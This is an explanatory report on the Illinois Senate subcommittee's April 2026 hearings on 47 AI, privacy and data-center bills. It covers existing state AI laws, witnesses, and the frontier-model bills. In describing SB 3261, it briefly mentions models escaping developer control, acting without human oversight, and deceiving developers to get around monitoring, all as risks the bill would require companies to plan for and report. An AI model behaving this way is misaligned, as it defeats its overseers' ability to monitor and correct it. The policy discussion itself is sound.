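# The Illinois Senate's April 2026 hearings on AI bills and what came of them

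## Illinois AI law and lawmaking before April 2026

On April 9 and 10, 2026, a subcommittee of the Illinois Senate held two online hearings on 47 bills about artificial intelligence (AI), consumer protection, privacy, education and data centers. The senators took testimony but did not vote. The hearings matter mainly because the legislature went on to pass the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), the act requires large AI companies to develop plans for reducing risk and to undergo annual independent audits. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the act's drafters followed similar laws in California and New York.

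### How a bill moves through the General Assembly

The Illinois General Assembly, the state legislature, has a Senate of 59 members and a House of 118. The 104th General Assembly sits from January 2025 to January 2027, so a bill that stalls in the spring of 2026 can in principle come back at any time before the term ends. Senate bill numbers start with SB and House bill numbers with HB.

A senator files a bill with the Secretary of the Senate. The bill gets a first reading, a formality, and then goes to the Committee on Assignments, through which the Senate's leaders decide where each bill goes next. SB 3240, by Republican Sen. Sue Rezin, was filed, read, and sent to Assignments on February 2, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3240* (2026). Assignments sent it to the Executive Committee on February 17, and a day later it reached that committee's subcommittee on AI and social media, which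 held the April hearings. Amendments follow the same route. One that Sen. Rachel Ventura, a Democrat, filed on April 27 reached the subcommittee two days later, after going through Assignments and the Executive Committee, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026).

Each stage has a deadline, which the Senate's leaders can move. On March 13 they moved the committee deadline for the bill that Ventura was amending to March 27, on March 27 they moved it to April 24, and on April 24 they moved it to May 15. The April hearings took place during the second of these extensions. A bill that misses its deadline and gets no extension normally goes back to Assignments, and its official history then reads "re-referred to Assignments". Assignments can still send the bill out again, so it is not necessarily dead.

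If a committee approves a bill, the full Senate can amend it at second reading and votes on it at third reading, where it needs 30 votes. The House then repeats the process, with 60 votes needed. If the House changes the text, the Senate must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. (For a House bill the roles are reversed.) The legislature then has 30 days to send the bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign it, veto it or return it with proposed changes. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. Lawmakers take up vetoes in a short autumn veto session and can override one with a three-fifths vote in each chamber.

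An Illinois bill can take months to become law after both chambers agree on it. The House concurred in the Senate's changes to HB 3773, a bill on AI in hiring, on May 24, 2024. According to Plural Policy, the governor received the bill on June 21 and signed it on August 9. It did not take effect until January 1, 2026.

A subject matter hearing is not part of this sequence. Witnesses testify and senators ask questions, but the committee doesn't vote, so the bills don't advance. The official notice for April 9, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), lists all 47 bills under "Subject Matter" and none in the section for bills awaiting a vote. Sen. Bill Cunningham, the Chicago Democrat who chairs the subcommittee, said the goal was to hear testimony in order to find the best path forward, as Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee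 holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. A bill's place on that agenda is therefore weak evidence that it had support.

The official histories also contain shell bills, which make a trivial change to an existing statute, such as rewording its title. The Illinois constitution requires three readings on three different days in each chamber. Late in the session, lawmakers can insert a new text into a shell bill that has already had some of its readings, without starting again. An ordinary bill can also change a great deal under the same number. The first version of HB 3773 dealt partly with lenders who use predictive software to judge a borrower's credit, but the version that became law concerns employment.

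### The AI laws already in force

In April 2026, Illinois had no general AI statute, only a privacy law that predates the current technology and several narrow laws about particular uses of AI. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, considered existing law adequate. Its senior director of government relations, Andrew Cunningham (not the senator), called the state's laws "adaptive" and said that people who misuse AI already face legal consequences, in a statement quoted in Schweikert's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*.

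Andrew Cunningham's best example is the Illinois General Assembly's 2008 *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA). It covers body measurements that can identify a person, including voiceprints, fingerprints, and retina or iris scans. Before a private company collects such data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must obtain a written release.

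Anyone whose rights under BIPA a company has violated can sue, as Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes § 20* (2026) sets out, so enforcement doesn't depend on a state agency. Lawyers call this a private right of action, and whether a new AI law should include one is a recurring dispute. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in August 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, so a company's exposure now depends more on how many people it recorded than on how often it recorded them.

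In December 2025 a woman named Cruz used the act against Fireflies.AI, whose software joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls to record, transcribe and analyze them. She had attended an online meeting that an Illinois nonprofit hosted. She says that she never opened a Fireflies account, never accepted its terms and never signed anything. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026) lists the three violations in her complaint:

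- Fireflies published no schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data.
- It gave participants no written notice that it was collecting voiceprints.
- It obtained no written release from them.

A second plaintiff, Ethan Fricker, filed a similar suit in federal court in Illinois, as Top Class Actions (2026) reported that March.

Both suits depend on whether the software extracts something from a voice recording that can identify the speaker, because a recording alone is not a voiceprint. The Cruz complaint argues that the product's "Speaker Recognition" feature must do this, but Workplace Privacy Report cautions that nobody has yet established it. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to end a similar suit against Meta because the parties disputed whether its systems could identify Facebook and Messenger users by their voices, according to *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit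 over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026). So the Chamber is right that an old law can apply to new tools. But BIPA covers AI only where the software measures somebody's body, so it offers nothing to someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot.

The law on hiring addresses AI explicitly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, the final form of HB 3773, amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination statute. It defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", as quoted in Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024), or use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. This wording makes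 an employer liable for a biased screening tool even if the bias is unintended. The ban covers decisions from recruitment to dismissal, including promotion and discipline, and employers must notify workers and applicants when they use AI for such decisions. A person who suffers discrimination can file a charge under the Human Rights Act or sue in an Illinois circuit court, as SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains.

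The legislature left it to the Illinois Department of Human Rights to decide when and how employers must give this notice. The department did not finish its rules before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. In December 2025 it was still discussing a draft with business groups, and the small-business lobby NFIB objected that the notice and record-keeping duties were an unreasonable burden on small firms. In April 2026 the Chamber complained that the law still had no rules, and Andrew Cunningham told Schweikert that compliance could be "extraordinarily cumbersome" as a result.

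The Illinois Department of Human Rights published proposed rules on May 15, with a public hearing scheduled for June 10 and comments due by June 29 (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). On June 2 it halted the process. The only reason it gave was a need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies". Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm for employers, called the halt a surprise move. The department does not appear to have proposed or adopted any rules since, so as of December 2026 the law is still in force without them.

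Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) describes what the withdrawn rules would have required of employers. They would have had to give notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, even if a person made the final choice. The notice would have covered the product and its developer, the decision, the system's purpose, the data it collects, the jobs concerned, a person to contact and the right to ask for an accommodation. Without the rules, employers have to guess at all of this. The Chamber's complaint is therefore fair about the duty to give notice, but it has little force against the ban on discrimination, which is clear without the rules.

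An older and smaller law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, requires employers to notify applicants, explain how the technology works and get consent before AI analyzes a video interview. The act contains no penalty of its own. JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* describes it alongside the hiring rules, which were still a draft at the time, despite the title.

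Pritzker signed a law on AI in therapy on August 1, 2025, and it took effect the same day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* says the law is meant to protect people who seek therapy from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to Open Minds' *Illinois House Bill 1806 Wellness & Oversight For Psychological Resources Act*, companies may not offer AI as a therapist, and licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. The state's licensing department enforces the law and can investigate, hold a hearing and impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Bill Sponsor (2025).

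The industry's objection to this law resembled much of what senators would hear the following spring. In *Pritzker signs 124 bill impacting Chicago pensions, AI, buses, bicycles and more*, Bishop (2025) reported that Neil Parikh, a co-founder of the AI therapy company Slingshot AI, said about 1,500 people in Illinois would lose access to care. Parikh also said the legislature had banned a technology when it could have worked out how to make it safe. The 1,500 figure is the company's own. The law regulates only therapy, so it leaves open what happens when a teenager confides in a general chatbot not marketed as a therapist. Mary Edly-Allen, one of the law's Senate sponsors, brought bills on children and chatbots to the April hearings.

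Illinois has also extended several existing laws to altered or synthetic images and voices. Since 2024, people have been able to sue anyone who spreads a digitally altered sexual image of them without consent. Since 2025, prosecutors have been able to bring criminal charges over AI-generated sexual images of children, and people have been able to sue over the unauthorized use of a digital replica of their voice or likeness. These laws apply to whoever makes or spreads the material and place no general duty on model developers to prevent it.

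### Frontier models, companion chatbots and torts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators can't easily write "most capable" into a statute, so they use the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model as a proxy. The proxy is crude, but a company can calculate it before release. Bills usually add a test of the company's size. The main Illinois bills reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a university laboratory or a start-up would not have those duties even if it trained a very large model.

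Companion chatbots are conversational AI products for social or emotional interaction. A user may treat one as a friend, partner or confidant, and the product may remember earlier conversations and keep a consistent personality. An airline's customer-service bot is not a companion chatbot. General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify because people use them both to write emails and to talk about a divorce, so a definition based on a product's purpose may not reflect how people use it. Rezin told the April hearing that children were forming "unhealthy dependencies" on such programs.

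Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm claim compensation from whoever caused it. Much of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case, so it can apply to AI without a new statute. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the company's hands, and the company can be liable even if it took all possible care. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a medicine, for example, a court would examine how the company tested the chatbot and what it knew in a negligence case, but would examine the chatbot itself in a strict liability case.

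Strict product liability applies only to products, however, and whether software that generates words is a product is disputed. At the first April session, Ventura presented a bill that would define AI as a product, and a software industry association opposed it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, testified that families were bringing many of the early chatbot suits under the common law of various states. Ramakrishnan called such suits an essential basis for further laws but said that they "absolutely are not enough" as the systems become more powerful.

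### The March 2026 primary

Illinois voters chose their party candidates on March 17, three weeks before the hearings, and the AI industry spent heavily on the Democratic contests for Congress. Most of the reported money came through Think Big, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with a candidate). Think Big is the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, a pro-AI group whose funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to CBS News.

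By the start of the final week, Think Big had spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd District and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean in the 8th, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Jackson, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. Another AI-backed group, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $1 million against Jackson (Fortune, 2026). Bean won. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Think Big, responded that the group looked forward to working with leaders who put "innovation over doomerism" (ArcaMax). Progressive critics of AI and cryptocurrency won the nominations in two other Chicago-area House districts, according to Weigel's *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois* (2026).

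*AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) combined the two industries' spending, and cryptocurrency groups accounted for much of the total. AI groups spent about $3.5 million in the Jackson and Bean races. Neither race put anyone in the General Assembly, where Democrats held more than three-fifths of the seats in both chambers. The results showed that AI groups could not reliably win races in Illinois by spending money, so they are unlikely to have deterred state legislators from taking up AI.

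Lawmakers also faced pressure from the president and from human resources professionals. Donald Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 opposing state regulation of AI, and just before the primary, human resources professionals from across Illinois came to the Capitol to talk to lawmakers about AI at work. On March 26, nine days after the primary, the subcommittee posted notice of the April 9 hearing.

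## The hearings of April 9 and 10 and the 47 bills on the agenda

The Senate Subcommittee on AI and Social Media took testimony on Thursday, April 9, starting at 1:30 p.m., and on Friday, April 10, starting at noon, according to Illinois General Assembly notices. Both sessions took place in "Virtual Room 1", and witnesses joined over Zoom. Sen. Cristina Castro, a Democrat like Cunningham, was the subcommittee's vice-chair.

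### Format, length and purpose

Some Senate committees met online that week, but the Revenue Committee had a hearing on Thursday morning in a state office building in Chicago, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). On Friday the full Senate held only a perfunctory session, in which the secretary read letters and resolutions into the record, according to the Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2026). Most senators therefore had little reason to be in Springfield. People who wanted to testify remotely had to apply in advance. Anyone could file a witness slip, a short form for registering support for or opposition to a bill.

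The subcommittee organized the testimony into panels by subject. Cutinello reported that senators presented their bills at a Thursday panel on AI and outside witnesses commented on them. *Integrating a Public Health-Informed Approach into Online Youth Safety Policy* (Hopkins, 2026) is a written statement addressed to a Friday panel called "Youth General". Each day's notice covers nearly the whole agenda and doesn't assign bills to panels, so the notices don't show which bills the senators discussed on which day.

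The Friday notice lists 46 of the 47 bills, leaving out SB 3368, Rezin's bill on liability for chatbot answers. This made little practical difference, because Rezin had spoken for the bill on Thursday. The legislature gave no reason for the omission. It may have been a clerical error, since two other bills appear out of numerical order at the end of the Friday list, as if added late.

Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, reported that the hearings lasted nearly 11 hours "over several days". That figure almost certainly covers only the two April sessions. Schweikert attributed all of it to a Senate subcommittee in the previous month, which rules out the House's hearings, and the Friday notice listed no further Senate sessions. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, wrote on the same day as Schweikert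 of "two marathon subject matter hearings" in April, so "several days" probably means two. The official notices give only starting times, so the total rests on Schweikert's report.

If that figure is right, each session averaged about five and a half hours. That left 14 minutes per bill for the sponsor, the witnesses and the senators' questions, so the subcommittee can't have examined every bill closely.

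Cunningham's stated aim of finding the best path forward makes sense because the bills overlapped so much. Sen. Graciela Guzmán and Sen. Mike Simmons each had a bill to stop landlords from coordinating rents. Sen. Laura Ellman and Sen. Willie Preston each had one on technology guidance for schools, with identical official titles. Three bills, two from Edly-Allen and one from Cunningham, proposed different rules for frontier developers. The subcommittee heard rival bills together and without a vote, so it could compare them before committing to any. However, Cunningham was not a neutral judge of the frontier bills, since OpenAI had initiated the one he sponsored.

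On April 10, the second day of the hearings, Senator Ventura became a co-sponsor of SB 3312, one of Edly-Allen's frontier bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026).

### The bills

The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media*, the subcommittee's official list, gives each bill's sponsor and short title. The 47 bills on the Thursday notice fall into nine groups by subject.

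| Group | Bill | Sponsor | Party | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 3261 | Edly-Allen | D | Safety and child protection plans |
| Frontier models | SB 3312 | Edly-Allen | D | Plans for managing catastrophic risk |
| Frontier models | SB 3444 | Cunningham | D | Safety rules and limits on liability |
| Chatbots and liability | SB 2995 | Ventura | D | Telling people they are dealing with AI |
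| Chatbots and liability | SB 3262 | Edly-Allen | D | Companion chatbot features for minors |
| Chatbots and liability | SB 3368 | Rezin | R | Liability for harmful chatbot answers |
| Chatbots and liability | SB 3384 | Ellman | D | Chatbot protocols on suicide and self-harm |
| Chatbots and liability | SB 3502 | Ventura | D | Product liability for AI |
| Social media and age checks | SB 2823 | Stadelman | D | Reporting of fraud on social media |
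| Social media and age checks | SB 3046 | Rezin | R | Pharmaceuticals and social media |
| Social media and age checks | SB 3264 | Ventura | D | Cyberbullying and online safety centers |
| Social media and age checks | SB 3454 | Rezin | R | Social media feeds |
| Social media and age checks | SB 3945 | Harriss | R | Age verification for adult content |
| Social media and age checks | SB 3977 | Ellman | D | Digital age assurance |
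| Social media and age checks | SB 4046 | Rezin | R | Age restriction on social media |
| Personal data | SB 1858 | Guzmán | D | Criminal justice data |
| Personal data | SB 1995 | Guzmán | D | Information and immigration |
| Personal data | SB 2255 | Peters | D | Surveillance and discrimination |
| Personal data | SB 2273 | Villanueva | D | Health data |
| Personal data | SB 2875 | Murphy | D | Consumer data privacy |
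| Personal data | SB 2994 | Ventura | D | Genetic and neural data |
| Personal data | SB 3180 | Ventura | D | Consent to AI training on users' content |
| Personal data | SB 3278 | Ellman | D | Household privacy and consent |
| Personal data | SB 3603 | Stadelman | D | Processing of consumers' data |
| Personal data | SB 3890 | Ventura | D | Consumer data privacy and AI |
| Rents and tickets | SB 1996 | Guzmán | D | Price fixing in rental housing |
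| Rents and tickets | SB 3602 | Stadelman | D | Ban on ticket-buying bots |
| Rents and tickets | SB 3678 | Simmons | D | Ban on coordinating rents |
| Work and health care | SB 2927 | Simmons | D | State study of AI's impact |
| Work and health care | SB 2993 | Ventura | D | AI that prescribes medication |
| Work and health care | SB 3027 | Simmons | D | Ban on AI in health care pricing |
| Work and health care | SB 3364 | Ventura | D | Notice of AI in decisions about people |
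| Work and health care | SB 3571 | Simmons | D | Layoffs due to AI |
| Work and health care | SB 3601 | Stadelman | D | Oversight of AI in the professions |
| Work and health care | SB 3702 | Guzmán | D | Registered nurses' use of AI |
| Schools | SB 3358 | Ellman | D | Technology guidance |
| Schools | SB 3492 | Preston | D | Technology guidance |
| Schools | SB 3735 | Martwick | D | Technology rights and biometric data |
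| AI-generated content | SB 3263 | Edly-Allen | D | Data on the origin of content |
| AI-generated content | SB 3901 | Edly-Allen | D | Evidence in family cases |
| Data centers and resources | SB 2181 | Stadelman | D | Data center reporting |
| Data centers and resources | SB 3030 | Rezin | R | Noise from cryptocurrency mining |
| Data centers and resources | SB 3120 | Murphy | D | Data centers and the commerce department |
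| Data centers and resources | SB 3761 | Simmons | D | Various data center rules |
| Data centers and resources | SB 3830 | Ventura | D | Data centers' water and energy use |
| Data centers and resources | SB 4004 | Rose | R | Aquifer protection |
| Data centers and resources | SB 4016 | Villivalam | D | Rules for the largest data centers |

Ventura's product liability bill is SB 3502. Cutinello's report of the first session lists it as SB 2502, but no bill with that number was on the agenda.

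| Group | Democratic bills | Republican bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Social media and age checks | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Work and health care | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Data centers and resources | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Chatbots and liability | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Frontier models | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rents and tickets | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Schools | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AI-generated content | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 40 | 7 | 47 |

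More of the 47 bills dealt with personal data than with any other subject. Only three, about 6%, dealt with frontier models, but the act that Pritzker signed in July also deals with frontier models.

Only some of the 47 bills concerned AI. Seventeen mention AI or chatbots in their official short titles, and a few others deal with AI without mentioning it there. For example, SB 3901, titled "Marriage Act-Evidence", would let either side in a family case ask the court to examine evidence that AI may have generated, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3901* (2026). A good part of the agenda concerned older complaints about technology companies, such as ticket bots and the sale of personal data.

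The 47 bills came from 16 of the Senate's 59 members. Ventura sponsored nine, which her office presented as a single package in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura’s historic AI protection package heard in committee*. Their subjects range from the neural data that wearable devices collect to the water that data centers use. Edly-Allen, Rezin, Simmons and Sen. Steve Stadelman sponsored five each. The bill counts therefore partly reflect the interests of a few senators.

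Rezin, Sen. Erica Harriss and Sen. Chapin Rose were the only Republicans with bills on the agenda. More than half of their seven bills concerned social media or age checks, and none concerned personal data. The agenda understates Republican interest in privacy, though. The subcommittee left eight of its 55 bills off the notice, including five of Rezin's. Two of those five were consumer privacy bills, and a third would have created a registry of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. The subcommittee did not explain the omissions, but it may have left out four of the eight to avoid duplicates, since their short titles were the same or nearly the same as those of bills on the agenda.

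### Who testified

The notices name no witnesses. The people who appear in press reports and published testimony are probably only some of those who spoke.

OpenAI seems to have been the only AI company to testify in its own name. According to Quartz (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer spoke for Cunningham's SB 3444 on the company's behalf and called for a federal framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed that bill and supported Edly-Allen's SB 3261. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its opposition public through the press in the week after the hearings. No account places an Anthropic witness at either session, so the senators seem to have heard only OpenAI's side of the dispute directly and to have learned of Anthropic's later.

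Three trade associations testified on Thursday. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed Ventura's plan to treat AI as a product. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, warned against a "patchwork" of state laws. Meghan Pensyl testified for the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce. *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl* (2026) addresses Cunningham, Castro and Rezin by name, which suggests that Rezin sat on the subcommittee as well as bringing bills to it.

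Pensyl distinguished everyday uses of AI, such as filling in forms that a person will check, from high-risk systems that decide whether somebody gets housing, health care or a job. The alliance supported a law requiring companies to run a risk management program for high-risk systems, with staff and procedures for finding problems throughout a system's life. Companies would also have to carry out impact assessments, which identify the harm a system could do, estimate how serious it would be and record what the company did about it. Only the attorney general would enforce these duties. The alliance wanted a single national law to cover frontier model safety because the subject touches on national security.

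The alliance did object to audits by outside firms. Pensyl said that no professional body certifies AI auditors, that standards for their work are unfinished, and that an audit might expose trade secrets or personal data. The shortage of qualified auditors is a problem, especially if a law requires audits soon after it passes, but without outside audits each company judges itself. Edly-Allen made that point in May, saying that lawmakers wanted "outside reporting rather than reporting from within", as quoted by Moore. The legislature sided with her by requiring annual independent audits in the July act.

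A fourth trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, released a statement on April 9 before the first session, but no account lists it among the witnesses. CCIA (2026) complained that vague definitions could cover ordinary customer service tools. It also warned that checking users' ages could mean collecting their identity documents or biometric data, which could endanger the privacy that other bills on the agenda were meant to protect.

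Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that works for AI safety laws, testified for regulation on Thursday. Cutinello reported three pieces of evidence that Wisor gave:

- At least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide following their use of chatbots.
- At least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons.
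- Attackers had reportedly used advanced AI in multiple cyberattacks over the previous year.

The second item is the strongest evidence, because companies have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products in a safety evaluation. In the lawsuits, families blame chatbots for deaths, but courts still have to decide whether the chatbots caused them. Wisor also cited polling in which most Illinoisans supported regulation, particularly to protect minors.

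Hopkins wrote a statement for Friday's youth panel on behalf of the Polarization & Extremism Research & Innovation Lab at American University, supporting SB 3264, Ventura's online safety bill. She used a public health framework in which primary prevention reduces risks across a whole population, secondary prevention reaches people who show early signs of trouble, and tertiary prevention limits the damage after an attack. Hopkins argued that primary prevention does the most good for the money. Online, it could mean teaching children to recognize manipulation or limiting features such as endless scrolling. Her main example of the danger was "764", a network that exploits and radicalizes children on the internet, which federal prosecutors in central Illinois had warned about in March. Her argument hardly involved AI, but the agenda covered much more than AI.

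Ramakrishnan of Yale, who spoke about tort law, is the only professor known to have testified. Two other people commented on the bills, but there is no record that they testified. Andrew Cunningham gave the Chamber of Commerce's views to a reporter, and Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised SB 3502 in Ventura's press release.

### The sponsors' case for acting

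Edly-Allen told the hearing that government had put no guardrails on social media and had got it wrong, so "we cannot afford to get AI wrong", according to Schweikert. Wimmer made much the same point in the release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, saying that a "15-year experiment" in trusting technology companies had failed.

The agenda gave the comparison some support. Seven of the bills still dealt with fraud, feeds and children's access on social media and other sites, about two decades after Facebook opened to the general public. In May, Edly-Allen said, according to Moore, that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. The Illinois legislature does most of its work in a few months each spring, so a product that spreads this fast can be in general use before a committee has held a hearing on it.

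The comparison supports acting early more than it supports any particular bill. SB 3261 and SB 3444 would both have acted early, but they differed sharply on who should pay if a model caused a disaster. Anthropic supported the first and OpenAI the second. Acting early can also go badly, as it did when the state's law on AI in hiring took effect without the rules it needed.

Ventura also said that AI was developing faster than people could understand its risks, and that without guardrails "we are effectively beta testing powerful systems on the entire public", as Cutinello reported. Her examples were automated systems that amplify bias when they screen people for jobs, housing and loans.

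Rezin, the only Republican sponsor quoted in the press reports, responded to the charge that regulation would hold the industry back. "This isn't about stifling innovation", she said, adding that minors needed guardrails and that technology was moving faster than the law. She also argued that a company that deploys AI should be responsible if the AI's advice costs people their life savings or injures them, and that large corporations should not be able to "hide behind a computer algorithm".

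This is a reasonable answer to the general charge, because few people think that protecting children from dangerous chatbots would end innovation. It doesn't answer the narrower complaint about vague definitions. Rezin's own bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3368* (2026), would apply to a chatbot that gives "any substantive response, information, advice, or action". Even if the bill is meant to protect children, that wording covers nearly every chatbot in use, including an airline's booking assistant as well as an AI friend.

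Rezin and the Democratic sponsors expressed similar views on the need for legislation. In the reported testimony, senators disagreed more sharply with the industry's witnesses, over liability and whether states should act at all.

### The House at the same time

The House also took up these subjects. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch had formed an AI working group of House Democrats earlier in the year to find an approach they could agree on. The two chambers had different calendars in 2026, and according to Moore, their discussions of AI were largely independent.

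On April 8, the day before the Senate subcommittee met, the House Executive Committee heard from mayors, unions and agriculture representatives about the effects of data centers on communities (Hytrek, 2026). This was the first of three planned House hearings on data centers. The second, in mid-April, covered energy and included utility companies and consumer advocates (The X Radio, 2026), and the third was to cover water. The Senate took up data centers in the same two days as everything else on the subcommittee's agenda.

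The House held its hearing on AI bills in early May. Several of those bills were closely related to Senate bills. HB 4705, by Rep. Daniel Didech, was the House counterpart of Edly-Allen's SB 3261. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* shows that HB 4799 had the same short title as her SB 3312. HB 5044 would have treated chatbots as products under liability law, much as Ventura's SB 3502 would have treated AI. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified for HB 5044 on May 4 (EPIC, 2026).

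Industry witnesses raised familiar objections at the hearings, but Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network, which advocated for start-ups, conceded that chatbots dealing with minors "need meaningful protections." He said his group was not asking lawmakers to leave them alone, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, opposed one bill because it did too little for consumers, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). That bill, Rep. Maura Hirschauer's HB 5756, would have required companies to tell customers when an algorithm used their data to set a price, and to let them opt out.

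Working separately was risky because the two chambers would eventually have to agree on a text. In mid-May, with about two weeks of the session left, Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who led the House working group, said House Democrats were still taking a "deep dive" into the Senate's proposals.

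## The bills on developers of the most powerful models

The three bills on frontier developers differed most on what a company should owe if its model contributed to a disaster. Edly-Allen's SB 3261 and SB 3312 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. Cunningham's SB 3444 would have left publication voluntary and rewarded it with a liability shield, which protects a company from damages claims if it has met stated conditions. All three counted a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it.

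### SB 3261: safety plans, audits and child protection

SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered large chatbot providers as well as large frontier developers. The annual revenue threshold was $500 million for frontier developers and $25 million for chatbot providers, whose chatbots also had to have at least a million monthly users and be likely to attract minors. The bill required companies in both groups to write a public safety and child protection plan, publish it on their websites and comply with it.

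A frontier developer's plan had to deal with catastrophic risk. The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covered three kinds of behavior:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
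- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Developers did not have to plan for a model giving out information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook.

The plan had to explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also had to cover models that the company uses only internally, which is sensible because a model could escape its developer's control before the public sees it.

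A chatbot provider's plan had to address the risk that a chatbot would talk to a child in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress. The bill defined this risk as arising in a chatbot operated by a frontier developer. Read literally, this faulty definition excluded a companion app whose owner had never trained a frontier model, which was almost certainly unintended.

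Most of SB 3261 concerned documents and reports, but one sentence would have banned large frontier developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The bill did not define "unreasonable", so companies would have had to guess which risks were covered, and the courts would have decided later. Neither of the other two bills contained such a ban.

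Frontier developers of any size had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they had 24 hours to tell the police or another appropriate authority. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights. They also included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception pointed to an increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Chatbot providers had 15 days to report the death or injury of a child.

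Every year, a large frontier developer had to hire an outside auditor to assess whether it had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether its redactions and public statements were justified. The company could keep the auditor's report private, but the attorney general could ask to see it. Large developers also had to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, with monthly updates on what the company was doing about them.

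The attorney general could sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation and a chatbot provider for up to $50,000. Smaller frontier developers also had to report incidents, but the bill set no penalty for not reporting them.

SB 3261's definitions, which determined what a company had to plan for and report, covered a model killing or injuring a child or causing severe emotional distress. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable for these harms, but it contained no such rule. It did not create or remove a right to sue, so families would still have depended on tort law. Edly-Allen dealt with lawsuits in a separate bill, SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which was not on the April agenda and covered suits over defective design and inadequate warnings.

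By the time of the hearings, SB 3261 had nine co-sponsors, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). One of them, Rezin, made it the only one of the three bills with a Republican co-sponsor.

### SB 3312: a narrower bill on catastrophic risk

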